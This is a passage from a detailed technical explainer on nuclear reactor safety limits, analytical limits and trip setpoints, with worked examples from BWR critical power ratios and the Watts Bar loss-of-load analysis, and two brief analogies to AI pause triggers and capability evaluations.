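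### Three limits for a BWR

In a BWR, dryout depends on how much heat the water has absorbed while rising through the whole bundle of rods. Engineers therefore compare bundle powers instead of heat fluxes at one point. The critical power is the bundle power at which some part of the bundle would dry out, according to a correlation. Dividing it by the bundle's actual power gives the critical power ratio. The safety limit applies to the smallest ratio in the core, called the minimum critical power ratio (MCPR).

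For fuel types that use the 95/95 criterion, the NRC's 2021 bases list limits of 1.06 for Global Nuclear Fuel's GE14 and Westinghouse's Optima2, and 1.07 for Global Nuclear Fuel's GNF2 and GNF3. These are closer to 1 than the PWR limits, which suggests that the BWR correlations predict their test results more closely. These limits apply only above a minimum pressure and flow. Below those minimums, a separate limit caps reactor power.

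The BWR pressure limit uses the same 10 percent allowance as the PWR limit, but different parts of the system have different design pressures. The vessel and the pipes that feed the recirculation pumps are designed for 1,250 psig, and the pipes leaving the pumps are designed for 1,500 psig. Adding 10 percent gives 1,375 and 1,650 psig, and the limit has to satisfy the lower figure.

The second complication is that the instruments measure pressure in the steam dome at the top of the vessel, but the pressure is higher at the bottom of the system, under the water. According to the bases, 1,325 psig in the dome corresponds to 1,375 psig at the lowest point, so the safety limit is 1,325 psig.

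The water level limit is simpler, because instruments measure the level. It is set at the top of the fuel that has been in use. According to the bases, the cladding could develop holes if the level drops below two-thirds of the core's height. In a core about 3.7 metres tall, the limit is about 1.2 metres above that point. The NRC chose the top of the fuel because operators can monitor the level there and still have enough margin to act. The limit also applies after shutdown, because decay heat can still damage uncovered fuel.

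### From 99.9 percent of rods to 95/95

Until recently, the MCPR limit had to ensure that at least 99.9 percent of the fuel rods in the core would avoid boiling transition during normal operation and expected disturbances. Engineers calculated the limit with a statistical model that combined the uncertainty in the correlation with uncertainties in the plant's power, flow and other measurements. In a core of 60,000 rods, the limit allowed an expected 60 rods at most to enter boiling transition.

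This limit depended on how power was spread across the core. Plants replace part of their fuel and rearrange the rest at each refuelling, so the limit often changed from one operating cycle to the next. Because it was a safety limit, it was part of the licence, and each change needed an amendment. A company can finish designing its next core only when it knows how much fuel the current cycle has burned, so companies filed these requests late and asked the NRC to review them in less than the usual year.

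The task force proposed the 95/95 criterion in August 2017, in TSTF-564. PWR limits were already based on it and usually changed only when a plant adopted a new type of fuel. The NRC's review guidance had accepted both criteria since at least 2007. NRC staff approved a revised version of the proposal in November 2018, and each plant could then apply to adopt it.

The new safety limit covers only the uncertainty in the correlation, so it no longer needs separate values for running with one or both recirculation loops. The standard specifications had used 1.08 for one loop and 1.07 for two because of uncertainties that the 95/95 limit leaves out, such as the uncertainty in coolant flow. In a core with several fuel types, the plant uses the highest limit among the bundles that are new or have been through one cycle, because older bundles produce less power and usually have much more margin.

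Plants still have to calculate the 99.9 percent value, which now appears in the core operating limits report. They also still use it to set the operating limit, the MCPR that a plant must maintain during normal operation. The operating limit is the 99.9 percent value plus the largest drop in MCPR that any analysed disturbance would cause. If the 99.9 percent value were 1.09 and the worst disturbance lowered MCPR by 0.20, the operating limit would be 1.29. The task force and the NRC could therefore say that the change did not alter the margin to boiling transition in normal operation.

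The change did affect the legal consequences of a bad disturbance. Suppose the 99.9 percent value is 1.09, the 95/95 limit is 1.07, and a disturbance takes the worst bundle to 1.08. Under the old rule the plant would have exceeded a safety limit, so it would have had to shut down and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. The new rule would not have required this, because the plant would still have been within the limit. The NRC expects the 99.9 percent value always to be higher than the 95/95 limit, because it includes more uncertainties and a stricter probability. Fewer events therefore count as exceeding a safety limit under the new rule, in exchange for a more stable limit and fewer rushed reviews.

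The 2017 proposal excluded fuel from the French company Areva, whose method for designing cores was different. The NRC later approved a limit based on TSTF-564 for the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, in amendments that let the plant load fuel from Framatome, Areva's successor in the fuel business.

### Fuel without a sharp failure point

For the fuel in water-cooled reactors, boiling transition and melting are fairly definite points, and safety limits can be set at a margin from them. Some other fuels deteriorate more gradually. Coated-particle fuel, used in high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, consists of uranium grains less than a millimetre across, each sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. Of the enormous number of particles in a core, a few have manufacturing faults and more fail as the temperature rises, so no single temperature separates sound fuel from failed fuel.

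For such reactors, the NRC's 2018 guidance on designs not cooled by ordinary water suggested replacing fuel design limits with limits on how much radioactive material may escape from the fuel and the rest of the reactor system during normal operation and expected disturbances. The designer would set these limits, and operators could check compliance by measuring the radioactivity circulating in the helium coolant.

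A release limit is closer to the harm the public cares about, and it avoids inventing a sharp threshold that the fuel does not have. Its weakness, which the NRC also identified in leakage from BWR cladding, is that the radioactivity appears only after some particles have failed. That delay matters less if failures are gradual and each one releases little, but a fast automatic shutdown would probably still need to act on temperature or power.

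Some research reactors have fuel temperature limits for a different reason. The fuel in the widely used TRIGA reactors, designed by General Atomics, contains zirconium hydride, which releases hydrogen when it gets hot. The hydrogen pushes on the cladding from inside, and its pressure rises smoothly with temperature. The usual safety limit for fuel in stainless steel cladding, 1,150°C, comes from comparing that pressure with the strength of the steel. Some TRIGA fuel elements contain temperature sensors, so operators can measure fuel temperature much more directly than operators of power reactors can.

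Limits are also hard to set for the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, where the Department of Energy tests fuels and materials, because experimenters keep putting new kinds of fuel in it. Sun (2017) proposed calculating realistic values and their uncertainties for the experiments, and keeping the result three standard deviations away from departure from nucleate boiling in moderately frequent disturbances. If the uncertainties were normally distributed and engineers knew the spread exactly, a rod at that limit would have about a 0.13 percent chance of losing good cooling, compared with 5 percent under the 95/95 criterion.

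Sun also proposed comparing these results with other possible markers of trouble: the first appearance of bubbles, the point where steam takes up a significant part of the channel, and the point where the flow becomes unstable. A limit based on the first bubbles would give the earliest warning but rule out many harmless conditions.

### Whether the limits are conventions

Because these markers and percentages are chosen, one could object that safety limits are conventions with little connection to where a barrier would fail. The NRC's own documents partly support this objection. The 2021 BWR bases call boiling transition a "convenient limit" and state that reaching it would not damage the fuel rods. They add that much of the test data shows BWR fuel surviving for an extended period in boiling transition.

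Rounding can also change a limit's value. The task force's original proposal rounded to the nearest hundredth and gave GE14 fuel a limit of 1.05. The version the NRC approved rounds up, which is probably why GE14's limit is now 1.06.

The reply is that experiments determine most of these numbers once someone has chosen the criterion. A company that wants a lower DNBR limit has to produce a correlation with less scatter, a larger database, or both, and the NRC can penalize weak evidence. This reply is strong for the boiling limits but weaker for some of the others:

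| Limit | What the number rests on | What is known about conditions beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| DNBR and MCPR | Tests on heated bundles, with a 95/95 bound | Fuel often survives the loss of good cooling |
| Fuel centre temperature | The melting point of the fuel, adjusted for burnup | Expansion of a melted pellet may break the cladding |
| Coolant pressure | A 10 percent allowance in an engineering code | New systems have held 125 percent of the design pressure |
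| BWR water level | The position of the fuel, plus room for operators to act | Cladding may fail if less than two-thirds of the core is under water |

The pressure limit is not tied to a stated probability of failure. The NRC warns that exceeding it may cause the coolant system to fail immediately, although every system has passed a test at a higher pressure. The warning may be reasonable for an old or cold vessel, but the 10 percent allowance does not show how likely failure would be.

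The choice of 95 percent is also a judgement, though the tests limit which percentages are credible. With 1,000 tests, about 50 results should lie beyond a 95 percent bound, enough to check how well the formula fits the data. Only about one would lie beyond a 99.9 percent bound, so a limit at that level would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. This was less of a problem for the old BWR criterion, because its 99.9 percent referred to the share of rods in the core, most of which were far from the limit.

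A marker can miss a way of failing, which is a more serious problem than convention. In a PWR rod ejection, for example, the traditional rule counts every rod that passes the DNBR limit as failed. According to an NRC document on such accidents, the main danger for low-burnup fuel is overheating after the loss of nucleate boiling. For high-burnup fuel, the main danger is that the pellet expands and strains the cladding. DNBR does not directly indicate this strain, so engineers need a separate limit for it.

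## Analytical limits: the trip point assumed in the safety analysis

The analytical limit is the point at which the safety analysis assumes the trip starts. It has to be short of the safety limit because pressure and temperature keep rising after a trip signal. Engineers determine the gap between the two limits by simulating disturbances such as a sudden loss of electrical load.

### Between the calculation and the instrument

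The NRC's draft of Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), called analytical limits "surrogate safety limits" because a plant protects its safety limits by protecting its analytical limits. It called for the settings that protect analytical limits to meet the same standard as settings that protect a safety limit directly. The final guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), drops the phrase "surrogate safety limits" but still treats "safety and analytical limits" together as the things a setting must protect.

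According to the preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), the International Society of Automation standard that the final guide endorses, section 50.36 requires a setting that corrects "the most severe abnormal situation anticipated". The current regulation refers only to "the abnormal situation", but engineers follow the stricter reading in practice. One trip has to protect against many possible disturbances, so the worst of them sets its analytical limit.

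Analysts find the analytical limit by simulating accidents, and instrument engineers work back from it to the trip setting, so a time delay can be left out of both calculations. For example, a pressure change takes time to travel down the thin pipe to a sensor, and a large valve takes time to move. The 2014 draft asked instrument engineers to identify the delays that the safety analysis already covers and explain how it covers them. The 2021 guide states more broadly that the analysis must bound both the real plant and the real equipment, since otherwise its conclusions "might not be valid".

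### A loss of electrical load at Watts Bar

*Accident Analyses*, chapter 15 of the final safety analysis report for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, shows how this works for a Westinghouse PWR. One event it analyzes is a sudden loss of electrical load, in which the generator loses its connection to the customers using its power. The report classes this as a fault of moderate frequency, which may trip the reactor but should not damage fuel rods, overpressurize the coolant system or lead to a more serious fault.

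When the load disappears, the turbine's valves cut the flow of steam. Steam backs up in the steam generators, the heat exchangers where reactor coolant boils water in a separate steam loop. As the steam side gets hotter, it takes less heat from the coolant. The coolant warms, expands and pushes into the pressurizer, where it compresses the cushion of steam and raises the pressure.

A real plant has several ways to stop this early. A turbine trip above about half power trips the reactor directly, before the pressure has risen much. Other valves can send the steam to the condenser or the atmosphere, and the pressurizer has spray and relief valves. The overpressure analysis ignores all of these. Engineers say that an analysis "takes credit" for equipment when it assumes the equipment will help, and this one takes credit only for the safety valves and the ordinary trip signals. It also assumes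 that the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stop when the load is lost, and that the automatic control system does not move the control rods.

The assumed starting state is pessimistic too. Analysts add 2 percent to the reactor's power to cover measurement error, and 6°F to the average coolant temperature. They subtract 50 psi from the pressure, although the danger is high pressure, because a lower starting pressure delays the trip and more heat builds up in the coolant before the rods fall. For a plant with the usual Westinghouse operating pressure of 2,235 psig, the simulated event would begin at 2,185 psig.

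The allowance for power shows that margin of this kind can be traded for higher output. The core's guaranteed output is 3,411 megawatts of heat, and adding 2 percent gives about 3,480. Several of the Watts Bar analyses instead start from 3,459 megawatts and add 0.6 percent, which also gives about 3,480. An analysis done at that total covers both cases, so a plant that measures its power more accurately can run at a higher power without coming closer to the barriers in the calculation.

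The analysis assumes that the high-pressure trip starts at 2,445 psig. The sequence from there is:

| Moment | Time after reaching the analytical limit | Coolant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Event begins | Before | About 2,185 psig |
| Pressure reaches the analytical limit | 0 seconds | 2,445 psig |
| Rods come free and start to fall | 2.0 seconds | Still rising |
| Rods have covered about 85 percent of their travel | 4.7 seconds | |
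| Peak | | Below 2,735 psig, the safety limit |

The 2.0 seconds cover the delay in the instrument channel, the opening of the trip breakers and the release of the rods. The rods then take 2.7 seconds to fall to the dashpots, water-filled sections at the bottom of their guide tubes that cushion the fall. The analysis assumes that the core's power is concentrated near the bottom, which the rods reach last, so they have little effect early in the fall. That power distribution is fairly rare in practice.

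The pressure rises enough to open the pressurizer's safety valves, which in Westinghouse plants normally open at about 2,485 psig. The valves keep it below 110 percent of the design pressure. The pressure therefore overshoots the analytical limit by at least about 40 psi but by less than 290 psi, which is the whole distance to the safety limit.

### The overshoot

The general rule for a variable that is dangerous when high is:

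analytical limit ≤ safety limit − largest overshoot

The overshoot depends mostly on how fast the variable is rising and how long the shutdown takes. At Watts Bar, a margin of 290 psi over 4.7 seconds allows an average rise of about 62 psi per second. If only the rods slowed the pressure, a faster average rise would reach the safety limit before the rods were most of the way in. An AI pause trigger would need similar estimates of how fast abilities were growing and how long the actual stop would take after the order.

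For pressure, this arithmetic overstates the trip's role. Watts Bar's safety valves are large enough to hold the pressure within 110 percent of design without an immediate trip, even if the plant loses all its means of removing heat. An analytical limit somewhat higher than 2,445 psig might therefore still satisfy the pressure limit.

Neutron flux can overshoot the trip point by much more. In another event analyzed for Watts Bar, a fault pulls control rods out of a reactor that is barely running, and the power rises extremely fast. The analysis assumes that the trip starts at 35 percent of full power, although the nominal setting is 25 percent. The power passes 100 percent before the rods can stop the reaction.

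The fuel survives the surge because it is very short. The pellets need time to heat up and pass their heat to the cladding, so the heat flux peaks well below the neutron power, and the DNBR stays above its limit. The surge also limits itself, since uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as the fuel gets hotter. The power rises so steeply that the ten-point error allowance has little effect on when the rods are released, so the length of the delay matters more than the exact trip setting.

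Watts Bar's assumed trip points, which its report calls "limiting" trip points, are analytical limits under another name:

| Trip | Value assumed in the analysis | Assumed delay until the rods are free |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, high setting | 118% of full power | 0.5 seconds |
| High neutron flux, low setting | 35% of full power | 0.5 seconds |
| High pressurizer pressure | 2,445 psig | 2.0 seconds |
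| Low pressurizer pressure | 1,910 psig | 2.0 seconds |
| Low coolant flow | 87% of normal loop flow | 1.2 seconds |
| Very low steam generator water level | Bottom of the instrument's range | 2.0 seconds, plus a deliberate delay at low power |
| Overtemperature delta-T | Varies with plant conditions | 8.0 seconds |

The trip is deliberately delayed because the water level in a steam generator can briefly swell or shrink without any real loss of water, especially during startup. Waiting gives the level time to recover and operators time to act, which prevents needless trips. The delay applies only below half power, where the core makes less heat, and the analyses that rely on this trip have to allow for it.

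### One event, two opposite sets of assumptions

Analysts at Watts Bar simulated the loss of load a second time to check the cooling of the fuel rods. This time they gave full credit to the pressurizer spray and relief valves, which protect the coolant system by lowering its pressure. Water boils more easily at lower pressure, so these devices bring the cladding closer to departure from nucleate boiling. With the pressure held down, the high-pressure trip no longer comes first. The overtemperature delta-T trip shuts the reactor down instead, and the DNBR stays well above its limit.

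The second simulation also starts from normal power, temperature and pressure, without the allowances for error used in the first. For events in which the DNBR is the main concern, Watts Bar combines these errors statistically and includes them in a higher DNBR limit, so adding them to the starting state would count them twice.

An assumption can thus be cautious for one barrier and optimistic for another, so no single worst case can establish every analytical limit. *Accident Analyses* likewise uses the high end of the range of the core's nuclear properties for some events and the low end for others.

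### The overtemperature delta-T trip

The overtemperature delta-T trip protects the DNBR, which no instrument reads, by comparing one measured quantity with a limit that the protection system continually recalculates from others. Delta-T (ΔT) is the difference between the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor and that of the coolant entering it. Leaving out the terms that correct for timing, the standard Westinghouse formula trips the reactor when:

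ΔT > ΔT₀ × [*K*₁ − *K*₂ × (*T* − *T*′) + *K*₃ × (*P* − *P*′) − *f*(Δ*I*)]

The terms are:

- ΔT₀ is the temperature difference at full power. With a steady flow of liquid water, the heat carried away is proportional to ΔT, so ΔT divided by ΔT₀ gives the power as a fraction of full power.
- *K*₁ is the fraction at which the trip would occur if everything else were normal. It is somewhat above 1.
- *T* is the measured average coolant temperature and *T*′ is its normal value at full power. Hotter water lowers the trip point by *K*₂ for each degree.
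- *P* is the measured pressurizer pressure and *P*′ is its normal value. Higher pressure suppresses boiling, so it raises the trip point by *K*₃ for each psi, and lower pressure reduces it.
- Δ*I* is the difference between the power in the top half of the core and the power in the bottom half, measured by neutron detectors with upper and lower sections. The function *f* is zero while the two are reasonably balanced and grows as they diverge, which lowers the trip point.

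Power concentrated near the top of the core is a particular concern because the water there has already absorbed heat on its way up, so the same heat flux is closer to causing a film of steam.

Suppose that *K*₁ is 1.09, *K*₂ is 0.0138 per °F and *K*₃ is 0.00067 per psi, which are typical values, and that ΔT₀ is 60°F. Under normal conditions the trip point is 1.09 × 60, or about 65°F. If the average coolant temperature rises by 5°F, the bracket falls to 1.021 and the trip point to about 61°F. If the pressure also drops by 100 psi, the bracket falls to 0.954 and the trip point to about 57°F. A reactor at full power has a ΔT of 60°F, so it would then trip without any increase in power.

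The formula is a straight-line approximation to the curves of permitted power, temperature and pressure that define the core safety limit. To choose the constants, engineers plot average temperature against ΔT and draw one line for the conditions at which the DNBR reaches its limit and another for the conditions at which the trip would act if every instrument error were in the unfavourable direction. At each pressure, the trip line has to stay on the safe side of the DNBR line. The analytical limit for this trip is therefore a set of lines rather than a single number.

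The formula relies on other protections. It has no term for coolant flow because a separate trip handles low flow, and it only has to work at pressures between the fixed low-pressure and high-pressure trips. It cannot detect a single unusually hot fuel rod because it uses measurements of the coolant and of the core's top and bottom halves, so limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) restrict how uneven the power may be. The NRC therefore describes the trip settings as protecting the fuel "in combination with all the LCOs".

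Temperature is also a slow signal. Coolant has to travel from the core to the sensors, and the sensors have to warm up, so the analysis allows 8.0 seconds for this trip and only 0.5 seconds for high neutron flux. The full formula partly compensates with a circuit that responds to how fast the average temperature is changing as well as to its value, so a quick rise lowers the trip point sooner.

This correction has a side effect when a fault at Watts Bar slowly withdraws control rods from a reactor at power. A fast withdrawal trips the reactor on high neutron flux before the water has warmed much, so the DNBR stays high. In a slower one, the heat flux and water temperature keep pace with the power, and the overtemperature trip acts instead. In some very slow withdrawals, the steam generators' safety valves open before the trip and remove extra heat. The coolant then warms more slowly, which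 shrinks the rate correction, so the trip comes later and at a lower DNBR. Because the fastest withdrawal is not always the worst, analysts simulate a wide range of speeds, starting from 10, 60 and 100 percent power. In every simulation, one of the two trips acted in time.

### Trips that no analysis relies on

Some trips have no analytical limit because no accident calculation relies on them. At Watts Bar, for example, the list of assumed trip points gives "Not applicable" for the direct trip that follows a turbine trip, and the loss-of-load analysis explicitly excludes that trip. In the startup event, two other neutron flux trips would normally act at lower power, but the analysis assumes the reactor trips only at the low setting of the power-range trip.

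It can make sense to leave a trip out of the analysis, which has to show only that the plant is safe with the equipment it relies on. All of that equipment must meet demanding standards for quality, testing and resistance to accidents. The sensors for a turbine trip are at the turbine, which at many plants is in a building that, unlike the reactor building, is not designed to survive an earthquake. If the analysis relied on those sensors, the plant would have to bring them up to the higher standard.

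These trips are still useful. The turbine signal stops the reactor before the coolant heats up, which reduces demand on the safety valves and leaves more margin than the analysis requires. They may also help in an event that nobody analysed, or if the trip that the analysis relies on fails. However, they occasionally cause an unnecessary shutdown. Watts Bar blocks the direct turbine trip below about half power, where its other systems can handle the extra steam.

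A trip with no analytical limit still needs a basis for its setting. The 2014 draft guide says engineers should use the relevant design bases where no safety analysis applies, meaning the functions and conditions the equipment was built for. Such a setting may be sensible even if no one has shown that it keeps a particular variable within a safety limit.

The same reasoning applies to backup systems outside the trip system. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns Watts Bar, told the NRC in 1992 that its safety analyses took no credit for AMSAC, which shuts down the turbine and starts the auxiliary pumps that feed the steam generators if the reactor fails to trip. AMSAC's circuits are independent of the reactor protection system. *Accident Analyses* puts the chance that random component failures would prevent a trip after a moderately frequent fault at about 2 in 10 million. The underlying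 study examined common-cause failures only qualitatively. Chapter 15 excludes a complete failure to trip from the events it has to cover, and AMSAC is required because that exclusion could be wrong.

### What makes an analytical limit wrong

An analytical limit is only as accurate as the simulation behind it, and it can become wrong even if the instruments do not change. The most direct cause is an event faster than the one analysed, which produces a larger overshoot. A slower shutdown has the same effect. Watts Bar's owner therefore had to show in startup tests that the real delays and instrument errors were no larger than the assumed ones, and technicians periodically remeasure the response times.

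A new load of fuel can also invalidate the limit. The overpressure analysis assumes that warming the water does not change the reactor's power. If a new core had more boron dissolved in its coolant, warming could raise the power, because the expanding water would carry some of the neutron-absorbing boron out of the core. The pressure would then rise faster than in the simulation. Engineers therefore check each reload against the assumed values.

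Errors in the computer code or its assumptions are harder to find. Watts Bar's engineers simulated the loss of load with a program called LOFTRAN, which models the reactor, the coolant loops, the valves and the trips. If such a program underestimated the overshoot, every channel could pass its tests while the plant had less margin than its owner believed. Only better calculations, experiments or a real event would reveal the mistake.

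General Electric reported a failed assumption of this kind in March 2005. The safety limits for its BWRs did not allow the plants to run above 25 percent power with steam pressure below 785 psig, because the standard method for predicting dryout was not approved at lower pressures. In the event at issue, a faulty pressure regulator opens the turbine's valves too far, so steam rushes out of the reactor and the pressure falls. When the pressure drops to a setting above 785 psig, the plant starts to close the main steam isolation valves, and their movement trips the reactor.

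General Electric found that the pressure could keep falling past 785 psig while the valves were closing, before the power had dropped below 25 percent. The plant could therefore briefly violate a safety limit with every device working as designed. The fuel was probably never in danger, since the power needed to dry out a bundle tends to rise as the pressure falls in this range. Several plants later kept the same trip setting and lowered the pressure in the safety limit to 685 psig, using newer dryout correlations that are valid at lower pressures.

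## The trip setting and the margin before the analytical limit

A correct analytical limit protects a barrier only if the reactor trips before the variable passes it. Because no channel trips exactly where technicians set it, the setting has to be short of the analytical limit by an allowance for error. For a variable that is dangerous when it rises, the rule is:

limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − total channel uncertainty

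The limiting trip setpoint is the least cautious setting that still leaves room for the errors. Technicians set the channel to the nominal trip setpoint, which must be at or below the limiting one. Licensees often set it lower, which adds margin.

### What the uncertainty covers

Tuley (1989), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, listed the errors for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Westinghouse had developed the method after the NRC questioned several utilities about their setpoints in 1977. Each error is a percentage of span, the range that the instrument covers. The errors come from four places:

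- The process itself can mislead a sensor that works perfectly. Hot and cold water may flow past a temperature sensor in layers, and a change in water density alters a level reading.
- The sensor has calibration errors, drifts over time, and responds to changes in the pressure and temperature around it. The equipment that technicians use to calibrate it has errors of its own.
- The electronics, in racks outside the containment, have similar errors, and technicians can set a bistable only so precisely. Tuley allowed for brief room temperatures from 40°F to 120°F.
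- An accident may expose the equipment to heat, steam and radiation that it never meets in normal operation.

Adding the errors would assume that they all reach their worst values at the same time and in the same direction. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. Independent errors of 3 and 4 percent combine to 5 percent instead of 7.

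Some errors are not independent in practice. When technicians test a sensor, they see only that its output has changed, and without records of how they left it they cannot tell drift from an earlier calibration error. Tuley added such errors together before squaring them. For the sensor in one water level channel, this gave 2.12 percent of span, whereas treating every error as independent would have given 1.41 percent. He added the allowance for accident conditions in full, outside the square root:

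total = √[(process errors)² + (sensor calibration + test equipment + drift)² + (other sensor errors)² + (rack calibration + test equipment + bistable setting + drift)² + (other rack errors)²] + accident allowance

Each bracket of "other" errors stands for several terms that Tuley squared separately.

Tuley claimed 95 percent probability at a "high" confidence level for the combined error. The 2018 edition of ISA's standard is stricter, as the NRC explained when it endorsed that edition. Engineers now have to bound each random error at the 95/95 level used for boiling limits (95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence), and the combined figure is also a 95/95 value. Earlier editions covered how to combine the errors but not how cautious each estimate had to be.

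If there are too few data for a statistical estimate, engineers may choose a bounding value, document the reason and treat it as a 95/95 term. The final figure can therefore include judgement that is not apparent from the 95/95 label. Outsiders also cannot check all the data. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has studied instrument drift for years, but its representative told the NRC's advisory committee in 2019 that non-disclosure agreements kept it from sharing the raw data. A commenter described this exchange in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021).

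### The high neutron flux trip

Watts Bar's safety analysis assumes that the high neutron flux trip starts at 118 percent of full power. Westinghouse plants usually set this trip at 109 percent. The instrument covers 0 to 120 percent power, so the nine-point gap is 7.5 percent of its span.

Westinghouse removed most of the individual errors from the public version of the Comanche Peak study as proprietary, so the errors below are typical values for this kind of channel. The exception is the last row, which includes Tuley's figure of 1.0 percent for drift in the electronics.

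| Source of error | Percent of span |
|---|---|
| Heat balance used to calibrate the detectors | 1.7 |
| Changes in the water between the core and the detectors | 4.2 |
| Temperature of the electronics | 0.5 |
| Calibration, bistable setting and drift of the electronics, added together | 1.75 |

The detectors sit outside the reactor vessel. Operators compare them every day with a heat balance, which calculates the reactor's power from the heat that the steam carries away, so the error of the heat balance largely replaces the drift of the detectors. The biggest error comes from the water that flows down between the core and the vessel wall. Colder water is denser and stops more neutrons, so the detectors read too low. The total is:

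√(1.7² + 4.2² + 0.5² + 1.75²) = 4.9 percent of span, or 5.9 percent of full power

The limiting trip setpoint is therefore 118 − 5.9 = 112.1 percent, so a nominal setpoint of 109 percent leaves a margin of about three percentage points.

Adding the errors directly would give a total of 8.15 percent of span, or 9.8 percent of full power, and a limiting setpoint of 108.2 percent. The usual setting of 109 percent would then be too high, so it is acceptable only if the errors are independent.

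The largest error accounts for most of the total. Even with perfect electronics, the limiting setpoint would rise only from 112.1 to 112.6 percent. A plant would gain far more room from a better correction for water temperature than from steadier electronics.

A licensee does not automatically get a less restrictive limit by installing better instruments. In 2006 the LaSalle plant in Illinois asked to raise its cooling pond temperature limit from 100°F to 101.5°F because it would install more precise thermometers. The NRC refused because LaSalle had not shown that the thermometers were accurate enough. The limit later rose to 101.25°F, according to a comment in the NRC's 2021 response.

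### Trips on falling variables

For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, the signs reverse:

limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit + total channel uncertainty

For a trip on a falling value, the nominal setpoint has to be at or above the limiting one. In one plant's table of *Reactor Trip System Instrumentation Trip Setpoints*, the reactor trips when coolant flow in a loop falls to 90 percent of its design value, and the total allowance between this setting and the analytical limit is 2.5 percent of span. Flow instruments at Westinghouse plants usually cover 0 to 120 percent of normal flow, so the allowance is 3 percent of flow and the analytical limit is 87 percent. Watts Bar's analysis also assumes 87 percent.

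The same plant trips when the water in a steam generator falls to 25 percent of the instrument's narrow range. The total allowance is also 25 percent, so the analytical limit is at the bottom of the range, as at Watts Bar. Errors that routine tests do not reveal take up 22.08 of those 25 points, so the setting is less cautious than it looks.

Accident conditions probably account for most of those 22 points. The analysis has to cover a break in the steam generator's feedwater pipe, which can fill the containment with steam. A level instrument compares the weight of the water in the steam generator with that of a separate column of water. Steam heats that column and makes it lighter, so the instrument reads too high when the real level is low. The distance between a setting and its analytical limit therefore does not measure a trip's spare margin.

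### Needless trips

Extra margin brings the setting closer to normal operation. A reactor at full power is nine points below a setting of 109 percent, and those nine points have to cover ordinary swings in power and errors that make the instrument read high. If the whole 5.9-point uncertainty applied in normal operation, a channel set to 109 percent could trip at a real power of 103 percent. The risk of an unnecessary reactor trip is smaller than this suggests, because the daily comparison with the heat balance removes most of the water-temperature error during steady operation, and two channels have to agree before the reactor trips.

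A needless trip stops electricity generation for a day or more. It also subjects the plant to rapid changes in temperature and pressure and makes it rely on the systems that remove decay heat. A setting that is too conservative can therefore reduce safety as well as output.

In 2014 comments on an NRC draft guide, the reactor company NuScale argued that the draft gave too much attention to small errors with little effect on safety, and that its statistical method was stricter than a 95 percent standard requires. A band that contains 95 percent of errors leaves 2.5 percent outside it on each side, and only errors on one side make a trip late. A setting based on that band therefore trips in time with 97.5 percent probability. NuScale said the extra strictness might cause more trips.

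For normally distributed errors, a one-sided 95 percent bound is about 16 percent narrower than a two-sided one. In the neutron flux example, it would reduce the uncertainty from 5.9 to 4.9 points and raise the limiting setpoint to 113.1 percent. This would not affect a plant that has three points to spare, but it could matter for a trip with little room between normal operation and the analytical limit. When a later commenter repeated NuScale's points, the NRC replied that ISA's committee had considered all the issues raised about the draft, but did not directly answer the argument about 97.5 percent.

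### Which number is the legal limit

Section 50.36 requires a limiting safety system setting (LSSS) but does not specify which of these numbers it is. Older specifications, such as one plant's *Limiting Safety System Settings, Reactor Protective System*, required the trip settings to be within the limiting values in a table. A plant that set its channels right at those values had no room for drift.

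Between January 1972 and June 1973, plants reported protective setpoints drifting outside the specifications more often than any other abnormal occurrence. According to ISA (2006), the main reason was that plants had chosen settings too close to the limit, and some settings were exactly equal to it. The NRC received so many reports, partly because its reporting rules were strict, that it considered drift as a generic safety issue, according to its *Issue 3 Set Point Drift Instrumentation*.

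The remedy was to put two numbers in the specifications, a trip setpoint and a less cautious allowable value. Technicians set the channel to the setpoint and judged the setting they found in later tests against the allowable value. For the low-flow trip above, the setpoint is 90 percent and the allowable value is 88.6 percent.

The gap of 1.4 points follows from the table's other columns. The total allowance is 2.5 percent of span. Errors that the test does not reveal take up 1.18 percent and sensor error 0.6 percent, which combine to 1.32 percent. The remaining 1.18 percent of span, or 1.4 percent of flow, is how far the electronics may drift while the channel still protects the analytical limit.

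Because a channel had both a trip setpoint and an allowable value, people could disagree about which was the LSSS. Tuley's 1989 study gave it as the allowable value, as did the standard specifications of the time. Ten years later, Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint. It told the NRC's advisory committee that technicians control the setpoint, because they restore the channel to it after every test, while the allowable value only describes the condition in which they may find the channel.

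NRC staff had designated the allowable value as the limiting safety system setting (LSSS) in the standard specifications. ISA's 1994 standard allowed the LSSS to be the trip setpoint, the allowable value, or both. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105, "Setpoints For Safety-Related Instrumentation"* (1999), all parties agreed that safety was not at stake. The committee recommended issuing the revision, which did not rule out Westinghouse's view, and the NRC issued it that December.

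### The staff's objection

In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's request for a licence amendment, the NRC became concerned that some industry methods produced allowable values that were not cautious enough. The dispute centred on a calculation called Method 3, which started from the trip setpoint and added the full amount the electronics might drift.

In the neutron flux example, the limiting setpoint is 112.1 percent, and the test can reveal calibration, setting and drift errors of up to 1.75 percent of span, or 2.1 percent of power. Method 3 would therefore give an allowable value of 114.2 percent. A channel found at that value is 3.8 points below the analytical limit, but the errors that the test cannot reveal come to 5.5 points. The channel would pass its test but might trip too late in an accident.

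Method 3 fails here because it uses the same margin twice. When the errors are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, those that the test can reveal lower the limiting setpoint by only 0.4 points, because they are unlikely to coincide with the worst of the other errors. Once technicians have found the channel 2.1 points too high, that error is certain, and the remaining margin must still cover the full 5.5-point allowance for the other errors. A safe allowable value is therefore 118 − 5.5 = 112.5 percent. An AI capability evaluation would raise a similar problem, since repeating it would reveal random scatter but not a flaw that every run shared.

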